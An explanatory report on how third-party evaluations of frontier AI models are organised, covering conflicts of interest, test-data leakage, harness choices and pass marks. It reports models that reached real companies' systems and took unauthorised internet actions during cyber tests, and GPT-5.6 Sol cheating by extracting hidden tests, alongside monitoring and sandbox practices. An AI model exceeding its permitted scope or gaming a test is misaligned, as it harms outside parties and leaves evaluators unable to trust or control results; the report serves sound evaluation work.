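The standard requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence, while Brundage and colleagues would also limit that dependence. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer could meet the disclosure requirement by saying so, but the conflict of interest would remain.

### Computing credits and judge models

Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 also assumes an evaluator can get enough access and computing power. They distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and model access. They count a charity's grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but a company's computing credits as only partly so, because the company can withdraw them.

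They applied this distinction to twelve African evaluation projects. No project that designed its own tests without controlling the infrastructure had more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, since they define independence to include being able to run and continue tests without a provider's approval. But they found a similar division of labour in three joint exercises by ten government institutes, where the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from annotating data to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. An institute in that position could not easily check a surprising result itself.

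Free credits for using a developer's models can make an evaluator dependent on that developer, even if the evaluator takes no fees. METR uses such credits for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that stopped providing them could disrupt work unrelated to its own models. There is no sign that any company has threatened to do this.

A sponsor could remove much of this pressure by buying the computing power itself. If the developer has to supply it, the contract should specify the amount and the conditions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights before a review begins, so that a developer can't restrict access once the evaluator finds something worrying.

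The role of a judge model is easy to overlook. Evaluators often use a language model to grade free-form answers because human graders are slow and expensive. If the judge comes from the tested model's developer, the developer supplies part of the scoring even without a formal say in it. An update to the judge could change the scores while the tested model stays the same. A judge trained on similar data might also accept the tested model's typical mistakes. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the judge's safeguards could make it refuse to grade the answers.

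The simplest remedy is to use a judge from another company, or an open-weight model that the evaluator runs on its own machines and keeps unchanged throughout the test. Human experts can grade a sample of the answers to see how often the judge is wrong.

### Responsibility for the test environment

The test partner is formally responsible for containment, but the developer usually supplies the model and sometimes writes the prompt. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real companies during third-party tests with misconfigured environments.

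Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cyber evaluation runs and found three such incidents, involving six runs, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model searches a simulated network for a hidden "flag" that proves it got in. Outside partners had created some of these tests and helped to run them.

The affected environment had internet access by mistake, but Anthropic's prompt told the model it had none. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could search for the flag. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

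Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to the models but acknowledges that the set-up contributed. Its preliminary explanation is that the models may have reasoned away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to solve the exercise.

Responsibility for containment was therefore split. The environment belonged to a third party, which was primarily responsible for keeping it closed. Anthropic supplied a model with reduced safeguards and gave the model a false description of the environment. Anthropic had relied largely on the environment's configuration and usually reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. It maintains that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, but acknowledges in the same account that its security work had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Either party could have prevented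 the incidents by checking the connection before the first run.

In August, the AI Security Institute, a government tester, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute needed a clear limit on what the model could do and a way to stop it in time. A check for open connections would not have helped, because the institute had given the model internet access deliberately.

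Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- **Isolation.** By default, the model runs in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model itself. The tester verifies this before every evaluation. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably stop a run that goes out of bounds.
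- **A trial of the sandbox.** Under close human supervision and without internet access, the tester has the model look for ways out and report any it finds.
- **Solvable tasks.** The tester confirms that each task has a solution, because a model that cannot complete a task often looks for other ways to finish it.
- **An explicit scope.** Every prompt states the permitted targets, actions and networks. It forbids internet access as an instruction and does not merely claim that there is none.
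- **Live monitoring.** An automated monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Anthropic says it follows these practices internally too. The precautions are sensible, but they also give the performer some control over the conditions of its own test. An evaluator may want to know what a model does when a task has no legitimate solution, but outside testers who follow the practices would avoid such tasks. Yet Anthropic later added a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope to its own tests, after its earlier checks had failed to reveal how badly the models could behave. An outside evaluator should be able to run the same kind of test in a sealed environment. The sponsor could get the developer's agreement to such exceptions before testing starts.

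### A cyber evaluation with four organisations

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a forthcoming model can break into company networks without human help. It brings in a university security group and a commercial testing firm that does no other work for the developer. The four organisations divide the six jobs as follows:

| Organisation | Jobs | Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Performer | It may advise on elicitation but has no say in the scoring |
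| Government institute | Sponsor and metric-setting evaluator | It gives the university a dated copy of the pass mark before the first run |
| University group | Data curator and publisher | It must report the measures that the institute chose in advance |
| Testing firm | Test partner | An engineer from the institute checks the isolation before each set of runs |

The university builds 40 simulated networks and has human professionals confirm that each can be broken into. The model gets ten attempts at each network, and the institute decides that it fails if it gets into 12 or more. The testing firm prepares the harness, seals the environment and watches the runs. Its contract makes it responsible for containment and names the person who can stop a run. The developer can also cut off access to the model in an emergency.

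Two organisations hold two roles each, so some conflicts of interest remain. The institute might want to move the pass mark after seeing the scores, but the university has the original pass mark. The university might exaggerate what its test measures, but it cannot replace the result the institute chose with a more striking one.

Suppose the developer offers to run the tests itself. It doesn't want an unreleased model's behaviour recorded on someone else's computers, and it can start two weeks earlier. The institute agrees and changes nothing else, so the developer is now both performer and test partner.

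Suppose that with good tools and a sufficient budget, the model has a 10% chance of getting into any network on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. It would get into about 26 of the 40 networks on average and clearly fail the evaluation. The developer uses a cruder harness, which reduces the chance per attempt to 3%. The chance over ten attempts falls to 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, so the model would get into 10 or 11 networks on average and probably pass.

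The networks, the number of attempts and the pass mark are the same in both cases. The developer may not have intended to influence the result. Its engineers could have stopped improving the harness once the score looked safe, while a firm with no stake in the launch would have had less reason to stop there.

If the institute can't reverse the decision, it could have the testing firm repeat the test on ten of the networks with its own harness. With good elicitation, the model should get into six or seven of them, compared with two or three under the developer's harness. Ten networks are too few for a precise estimate, but a gap that large would be good reason to repeat the full test before accepting a pass.

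## Keeping test data out of the developer's hands

The university group in the four-organisation cyber evaluation can keep its 40 simulated networks away from the developer until the first run. Once the test starts, everything the model reads passes through the developer's servers, so the networks can't stay sequestered the way TrojAI's test data did.

The data curator has to keep the items secret before the test and then decide whether they are still fit for testing the next model. Answers are easier to protect than questions, because the test partner can grade the model's output on its own machines. But a developer that has kept the questions can pay specialists to work out the answers. Items can also leak by accident, for instance if a developer trains a later model on logged customer queries without removing the test items.

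### Four ways to guard test items

| Arrangement | What it protects against | What it leaves open | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public items | Hidden errors and uncheckable scores, since anyone can inspect the items | Training on the items | Very little |
| Semi-private items, sent to the developer's servers under a no-retention agreement | Publication, and accidental training on stored queries | A developer that breaks the agreement | A contract, and new items as exposure builds up |
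| Fully private items, run only on models that the evaluator hosts | Copying by the developer | Leaks from the curator's own staff | Secure computers, and no test of a closed model unless the developer hands over the weights |
| Items rewritten for each test | Leaks from earlier tests | Leaks of the new items before the test | Experts' time, and scores that are hard to compare between tests |

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, uses the first three arrangements. Its public tasks are for practice. It sends the semi-private tasks to commercial models on the companies' servers and accepts some risk of a leak. It reserves the private tasks for a competition in which entrants submit programs that run without an internet connection. A program without a connection can't call a closed model, so ARC Prize can't use its best-guarded tasks on the most capable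 systems and verifies their scores on the semi-private set instead.

A no-retention agreement is easy to arrange when the developer already sells one. OpenAI offers "Zero Data Retention" to eligible business customers, according to its September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. But the evaluator has to trust the developer not to keep its queries, unless special hardware hides them from the developer.

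If a model's weights are public, the evaluator can avoid the developer's servers without buying its own. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on the hosting service Fireworks "for data security", according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. On public benchmarks, the model did equally well on Fireworks and on DeepSeek's own servers. But Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch scored the model on a random 100 problems instead of 290, which made the result less precise.

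Replacing the test items can change a score substantially. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that models might have learned about old flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Some of the drop may have come from the new flaws being harder to exploit, and OpenAI gives no way to separate this from the effect of prior exposure. OpenAI also built and ran the new version, so the performer was still the data curator even though the items were new to the model.

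New test questions are expensive when experts have to write and grade them. Scientific American describes a mathematics test whose organisers asked for new problems from many fields and paid expert graders, who spent two days at Harvard reviewing the models' answers.

Tests made of unsolved problems have no answer key to leak. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. Astra solved two of them (3%), and four other models solved none. Once a solution is published, it can end up in training data, and 17 of the problems had been solved by late October. Epoch AI therefore compares the date of each solution with the date at which each model's training data ends. So far,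 every solution is later than every model's cutoff. This approach only works in fields where software can check an answer that nobody knew in advance, which rules out most questions about laboratory work.

### Who owned FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch's benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The answer is usually a number or a formula, so a program can grade it. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI, whose models the benchmark would test, had paid for it.

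The terms, as set out in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, were as follows:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It may see the problems and the solutions, except for a held-out set.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. It needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.
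- For a held-out set of 50 problems, OpenAI receives the problem statements but not the solutions.

OpenAI was both the sponsor and, whenever Epoch tested one of its models, the performer. Epoch held the other roles. The restriction on sharing deserves more attention than it got, because it prevents outside mathematicians from auditing the problems unless one of the tested companies agrees. It also gives OpenAI practice material that its competitors don't have.

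Epoch's contract with OpenAI barred it from naming the company publicly without permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December. It then updated its paper to name OpenAI, but didn't say who owned the problems or could see them until January 2025, after contributors and others had objected. Many of the contributing mathematicians didn't know that an AI company was paying, although the contract had never stopped Epoch from telling them.

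Epoch conceded most of this. In a reply under the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, it wrote that its mathematicians "deserved to know who might have access to their work" and that it should have made openness with them a condition of the deal. It has since promised to tell all contributors about funding and data access before they take part.

Epoch said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI that OpenAI would not train on the problems. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* urged Epoch to get this in writing and offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse. OpenAI staff said they had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. There is no evidence that they did, but the commenter was right that the agreement should be in writing. It should also cover more than training, because a company that never trains on the problems can still test several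 versions of a model on them and release the one that scores best, which also fits the model to the test, though more slowly.

Epoch's first reply referred to the held-out set as if it already existed, but the project's lead mathematician then said his team was still developing it. He said Epoch could not vouch for OpenAI's reported o3 score until the set was ready, although he believed the score was accurate.

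The economist Paul Romer objected to the held-out set in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance, but under the agreement OpenAI would own and receive the statements of all the problems. He was right that withholding only the solutions is a weak protection, since OpenAI employs people who could solve many of the problems or write similar ones for practice. Epoch can't avoid some exposure, because it has to send the statements to OpenAI's servers to test a closed model. But receiving the statements months before a test, rather than during it, lets a company prepare the model being tested and not only later ones.

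Because OpenAI had its own copy, it could also run the test without Epoch. It reported that o3-mini solved 32% of the problems, while Epoch's own run gave 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing power, or that the scores may have differed because OpenAI used a set of 180 problems and Epoch a set of 290. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right because they had neither the problems nor OpenAI's set-up.

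Epoch later added 50 harder problems, called Tier 4, and kept some of them from OpenAI entirely. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports how many of the non-public problems and solutions OpenAI had. In Tiers 1–3, the original set, OpenAI had all 290 non-public problems and the solutions to all but 53. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 non-public problems, with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions.

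"Held out" here means that Epoch never gave OpenAI the problems, though it did send them to OpenAI's servers whenever it tested an OpenAI model. It tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because its usual software kept timing out. Published work can also help a model solve a secret problem. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

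### Checking for a leak

Suppose a model answers 80% of 200 items that the developer has seen and 62% of 50 held-out items. The gap is 18 points. To judge whether chance could explain it, divide the gap by its standard error, the typical size of the random variation in such a gap:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two scores, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of items. The first term under the root is 0.8 × 0.2 / 200 = 0.0008, and the second is 0.62 × 0.38 / 50 = 0.0047. The standard error is therefore about 7.4 points, and *z* is about 2.4. By the usual convention, a *z* above 1.96 is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. The gap here is significant and is decent evidence of a leak.

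With only 20 held-out items and the same two scores, the standard error rises to about 11 points and *z* falls to about 1.6. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine, so the curator couldn't conclude much.

A curator should choose the size of the held-out set according to the smallest leak it wants to catch. With 31 held-out items, an 18-point gap between seen and held-out scores is just statistically significant, but random variation would hide a real leak of that size about half the time. To have an 80% chance of catching it, the curator needs about 70 held-out items, or about 440 if the leak adds only 10 points. No number of held-out items would give the same chance of catching a 5-point leak, because the scores on the 200 seen items are too uncertain.

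These numbers are hard to reach when each item takes an expert days to write. The held-out items also lose some value with each use, because the test partner has to send them to the developer's servers. A curator that wants 70 unexposed items for each of four model releases a year needs 280 new ones. By comparison, FrontierMath had 350 problems in total.

The calculation assumes that the two sets are equally hard. The simplest way to make that likely is to write all the items first and then decide at random which ones to hold out. Epoch's published checks show why this matters:

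| Model and problem set | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

The gap in Tiers 1–3 is in the direction that a leak would produce, but its standard error is about 7.5 points, so *z* is only about 1.3. Epoch AI reports that neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro gaps is statistically significant. With 53 held-out problems, a gap would have to be at least about 15 points to be significant.

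In Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems that OpenAI had never received. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* correctly concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", but the formula gives a *z* of about 2.4 in the opposite direction, as large as in the invented example. The formula is rough for sets this small, but the most likely explanation is that the held-out problems happened to be easier for these models. If so, a moderate leak could have raised the scores on the other 28 problems without anyone noticing.

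Epoch could check whether the two sets differ in difficulty by testing models from companies that had no access to any of the problems. If a competitor's model scored 30 points higher on the held-out problems, those problems would be easier by roughly that much, and an OpenAI model that scored equally on both sets would look suspicious. This comparison needs even more problems, because it combines the random errors in two score gaps, one for each model.

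### The corrected problem set

FrontierMath's problems contained mistakes, as TrojAI's test data had. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review with AI assistance had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After human review the figure was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the details of the new version of 12 June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems:

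| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, yet the errors remained through more than a year of published scores. The correction raised all the models' scores but left their ranking broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts. Comparisons between models were therefore more reliable than the scores themselves, which had understated how much of such mathematics the models could do.

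A curator that uses AI to look for errors should be careful about where the AI runs. If the curator uses a closed model, it has to send the problems to a developer, probably with the answers.

Tier 4 did not stay difficult for long after the correction. In September OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems Epoch uses for scoring (the other two of the 43 are public). By 12 September, about 14 months after Tier 4's launch, Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported.

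A leak can't be the main explanation for Astra's score. Epoch had held out 20 Tier 4 problems and removed only seven from the whole tier, so at least 13 held-out problems remained. Unless Epoch had since shared some of those, Astra solved all or all but one of them.

### The SWE-bench audits

Public benchmarks can have bad items too. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming tasks in which a model has to fix a real bug in open-source software, and automated tests check whether the fix works. Academic researchers built the original benchmark, and OpenAI had programmers screen the tasks for this subset in 2024.

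In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the tasks, which it had picked because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks (16% of the full set), had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the tasks in training, and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale, also found many faulty tests.

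Having outsiders write both benchmarks did not make the tests correct. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the faults, including those in a set it had screened itself. A developer is well placed to find such faults because it has many failed attempts to study and engineers who can tell whether a rejected fix was right. SWE-bench Verified is public, so anyone who doubts the audit can check the tasks.

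But OpenAI had a reason to look for tests that reject correct work, because they lower its models' scores. Its audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on tasks that models often fail, so it was less likely to find tests that accept bad work, which raise scores and would mostly be among the tasks that models pass. A developer might also be quicker to criticise a benchmark on which its competitors do well.

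On a test of dangerous knowledge, errors in the answer key help the developer by making its model look less capable. Suppose a model can answer 70% of the ministry's 200 virology questions, but the key is wrong on 40% of them. If the model never matches a wrong answer, it scores 42%, and the developer has no reason to report the errors.

The sponsor should therefore have someone other than the curator and the developer check a random sample of the items before the first test, including items that models get right. If one item in ten is faulty, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one faulty item.

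The developer may still challenge an item afterwards, but someone else should rule on the challenge and apply any correction to every model. Epoch did something close to this in January 2026, when it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One problem had a faulty grading program, so Epoch regraded the models' existing answers. The other was badly worded, so Epoch gave the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4.

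## Setting the metric, the harness and the pass mark

Even when test items are sound and well guarded, the result depends on decisions about what counts as solving a task, what software surrounds the model, which runs go into the published figure and what score is a pass. In 2026, one such decision changed a measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from about 11 hours to more than 270. Another raised GPT-6 Astra's score on a puzzle benchmark from 62.7% to 99.9%.

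### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tests models on more than a hundred software tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length means the time a human expert would take, and the model may be much faster.

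METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks in June and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested using the same type of harness. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

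METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

METR's standard rule is to count runs in which the model cheated as failures. This makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work, but it assumes that the model would have failed without cheating. Counting these runs as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

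A simplified example shows why a few long tasks matter so much. METR's method fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the success rate against the logarithm of task length. Suppose a model solves 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The curve crosses 50% at eight hours. Now suppose the model also cheated on half of the 16-hour tasks and the evaluator counts those runs as successes, which raises the success rate on 16-hour tasks to 70%. The curve becomes so flat that it crosses 50% only at about 140 hours, although no task in the example takes longer than 16 hours.

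METR published all three figures and warned that none was a robust measurement. The lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR concluded from the long-term trend, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond the state of the art. That conclusion seems reasonable, but part of the evidence for it came from OpenAI, the performer.

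Better tasks can reduce the problem. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, it changed or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It also switched testing software, so it re-estimated 14 models under the new set-up. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Tasks like this are harder to cheat on, but the score is the evaluator's opinion.

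### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that tests how efficiently a system learns something new. The games come without instructions, so a model has to explore each one, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with the median person who completed the level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so 100% is well above ordinary human performance.

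OpenAI objected to the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

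ARC Prize had kept the harness simple because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of people who build a system for one test. The Decoder describes a trial with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The result is a good argument against harnesses built for particular games, but a much weaker one against memory settings that work the same way for every task and that OpenAI's customers already use.

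When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own context management, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

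| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. It now publishes both kinds of result and labels each one.

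OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark at 99.9%, and many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without saying that the lower score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made the mismatched comparison. It adds that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so Astra isn't the only model that benefits from better software.

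The 99.9% is also the best of six runs, one at each reasoning effort. Picking the best run hardly matters here, since the lowest score is 96.7%, but on a noisier test it can change the ranking.

### Picking the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that companies could test many unreleased variants privately and publish a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first quarter of 2025. The paper found no private variants from academic laboratories.

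To see how much selection could raise a score, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that all providers could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It pointed out that the two identical submissions had overlapping margins of error. It estimated the gain from private testing at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that new votes would gradually remove even that.

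The size of the gain is easy to estimate. Suppose a company submits ten equally good variants. Each score equals the true level plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the ten has an expected value, in standard errors, of

∫ *x* · 10 φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)⁹ d*x* ≈ 1.54

where φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x* and Φ(*x*) is the chance that one error falls below *x*. The company can therefore expect its best score to be about 1.5 standard errors too high, even though no variant is better than the others. With two variants the figure is about 0.6, with 27 it is 2.0 and with 50 it is about 2.2.

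The identical submissions had 95% margins of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of ten such scores would be about 16 points too high, and the best of 27 about 21. With 3,000 votes, the standard error falls to about 6 points, so the best of 50 would be about 14 points too high, not far from LMArena's estimate. Singh and colleagues claim larger gains, of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and 50 points for 20 variants in another.

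So LMArena is probably right about the size of the effect. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also fairly distinguishes finding a truly better variant, which helps users, from publishing a lucky score. But overlapping margins of error don't resolve the complaint, because choosing the best score exploits random error. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first public response didn't address cherry-picking.

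Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena still allows multiple private variants, but it marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This deals with luck reasonably well because the leaderboard keeps collecting votes. A safety test before a launch usually has no second stage in which new data could correct a lucky score.

On a test of dangerous knowledge, the developer would pick the lowest score. Suppose a model can answer half the virology questions of a certain kind, and it passes if it scores below 45% on a sample of 200. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so the model has roughly an 8% chance of passing by luck. If the developer can submit ten equally knowledgeable versions, each tested on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 56%.

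### Settling the choices in advance

The first remedy is to preregister the evaluation in a written plan dated before the first scored run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define in advance exactly what they want to measure and what they leave out. The plan should also fix the scoring, the number of attempts, the budget and the treatment of refusals and crashed runs. In light of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, it should also define cheating and state how much of it makes the result inconclusive. METR already had a rule for scoring cheating runs, so nobody could accuse it of choosing the 11.3-hour result after seeing the alternatives.

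Each choice then needs a named owner, or the party with the most at stake will tend to make it by default. One reasonable division is:

| Choice | Owner | Developer's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to measure and how to score it | Metric-setting evaluator | Comments before testing starts |
| Whether a run was cheating | Metric-setting evaluator, with a second reviewer | Supplies the model's reasoning where it can |
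| Harness and budget | Test partner, within the plan | Written advice by a fixed date |
| Version of the model | Developer | States whether it is the version for release |
| Runs that count towards the result | Metric-setting evaluator | None |

The owner should have no stake in the outcome. At ARC Prize, staff and board members with an interest in a company, such as shares or a pending job, take no part in decisions about testing it or publishing its results. Three outside academics review the general method, but not individual results.

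The harness should not change once scored runs begin. If no single harness suits the question, the evaluator can report results from two, as ARC Prize did. Either way, readers need the settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations. Where several organisations had reported one, their scores often differed noticeably.

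The report should then account for every run, including failed ones. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. ARC Prize uses a single run at each reasoning effort level, promises to explain any level it leaves out, and refuses to let companies use its evaluations as a development tool. Its policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more, up to $49,791, and ARC Prize's post on Astra doesn't explain the exception. Nobody seems to have gained from the exception, but readers can't judge it without knowing the reason.

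Corrections belong in the same record. OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publishing it, according to a Fortune investigation summarised by TNW. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the new version of ExploitBench went from 5.5% to 11.5%, because OpenAI had switched to a reasoning level that it doesn't sell. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what changed when they revise a score.

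Evaluators should still investigate surprises. If a model cheats in a way nobody foresaw, for example, the evaluator should try other ways of scoring the runs. It should label these findings as exploratory and report them separately from the planned result. Otherwise readers can't tell how many analyses it tried.

### Using the developer's help

A frozen harness is of little use if it is poor. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) argues that "avoidable under-elicitation is a measurement failure". GPT-5.5, for instance, did better on OpenAI's long cyber exercises when the harness used compaction. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI rightly says that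 evaluators should report a score that is still rising at the highest budget tested as a lower bound.

In the playbook, the choice of harness depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. To find out what a model can do, an evaluator should use the strongest set-up a capable user could plausibly build. To compare models, it should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses. To test safeguards, it should give the attacker the tools and budget a real attacker would have.

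An evaluator that refuses the developer's advice may choose poor settings and make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI now gives evaluators specific advice on elicitation, and METR received a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run its models in Codex at least as a baseline, which is sensible. The playbook's suggestion to use Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents is more doubtful, because Codex may suit OpenAI's models best.

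How much to trust the developer's advice depends on the test. On ARC-AGI-3, advice that raises the score also helps the developer sell the model. On a test of dangerous capabilities, advice that raises the score works against the developer's interest in a quick release, so there is less reason to suspect it. The greater worry on such a test is that the developer will leave out useful advice.

The cyber evaluation with 40 simulated networks could use the developer's help in this way:

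1. The developer sends its advice in writing by a fixed date, and the institute keeps a copy.
2. The testing firm tries the advice on practice networks that are not part of the test.
3. The firm builds one harness of its own and one that follows the advice. The institute freezes both.
4. The firm runs both on all 40 networks. The developer sees no scores until the runs are complete.
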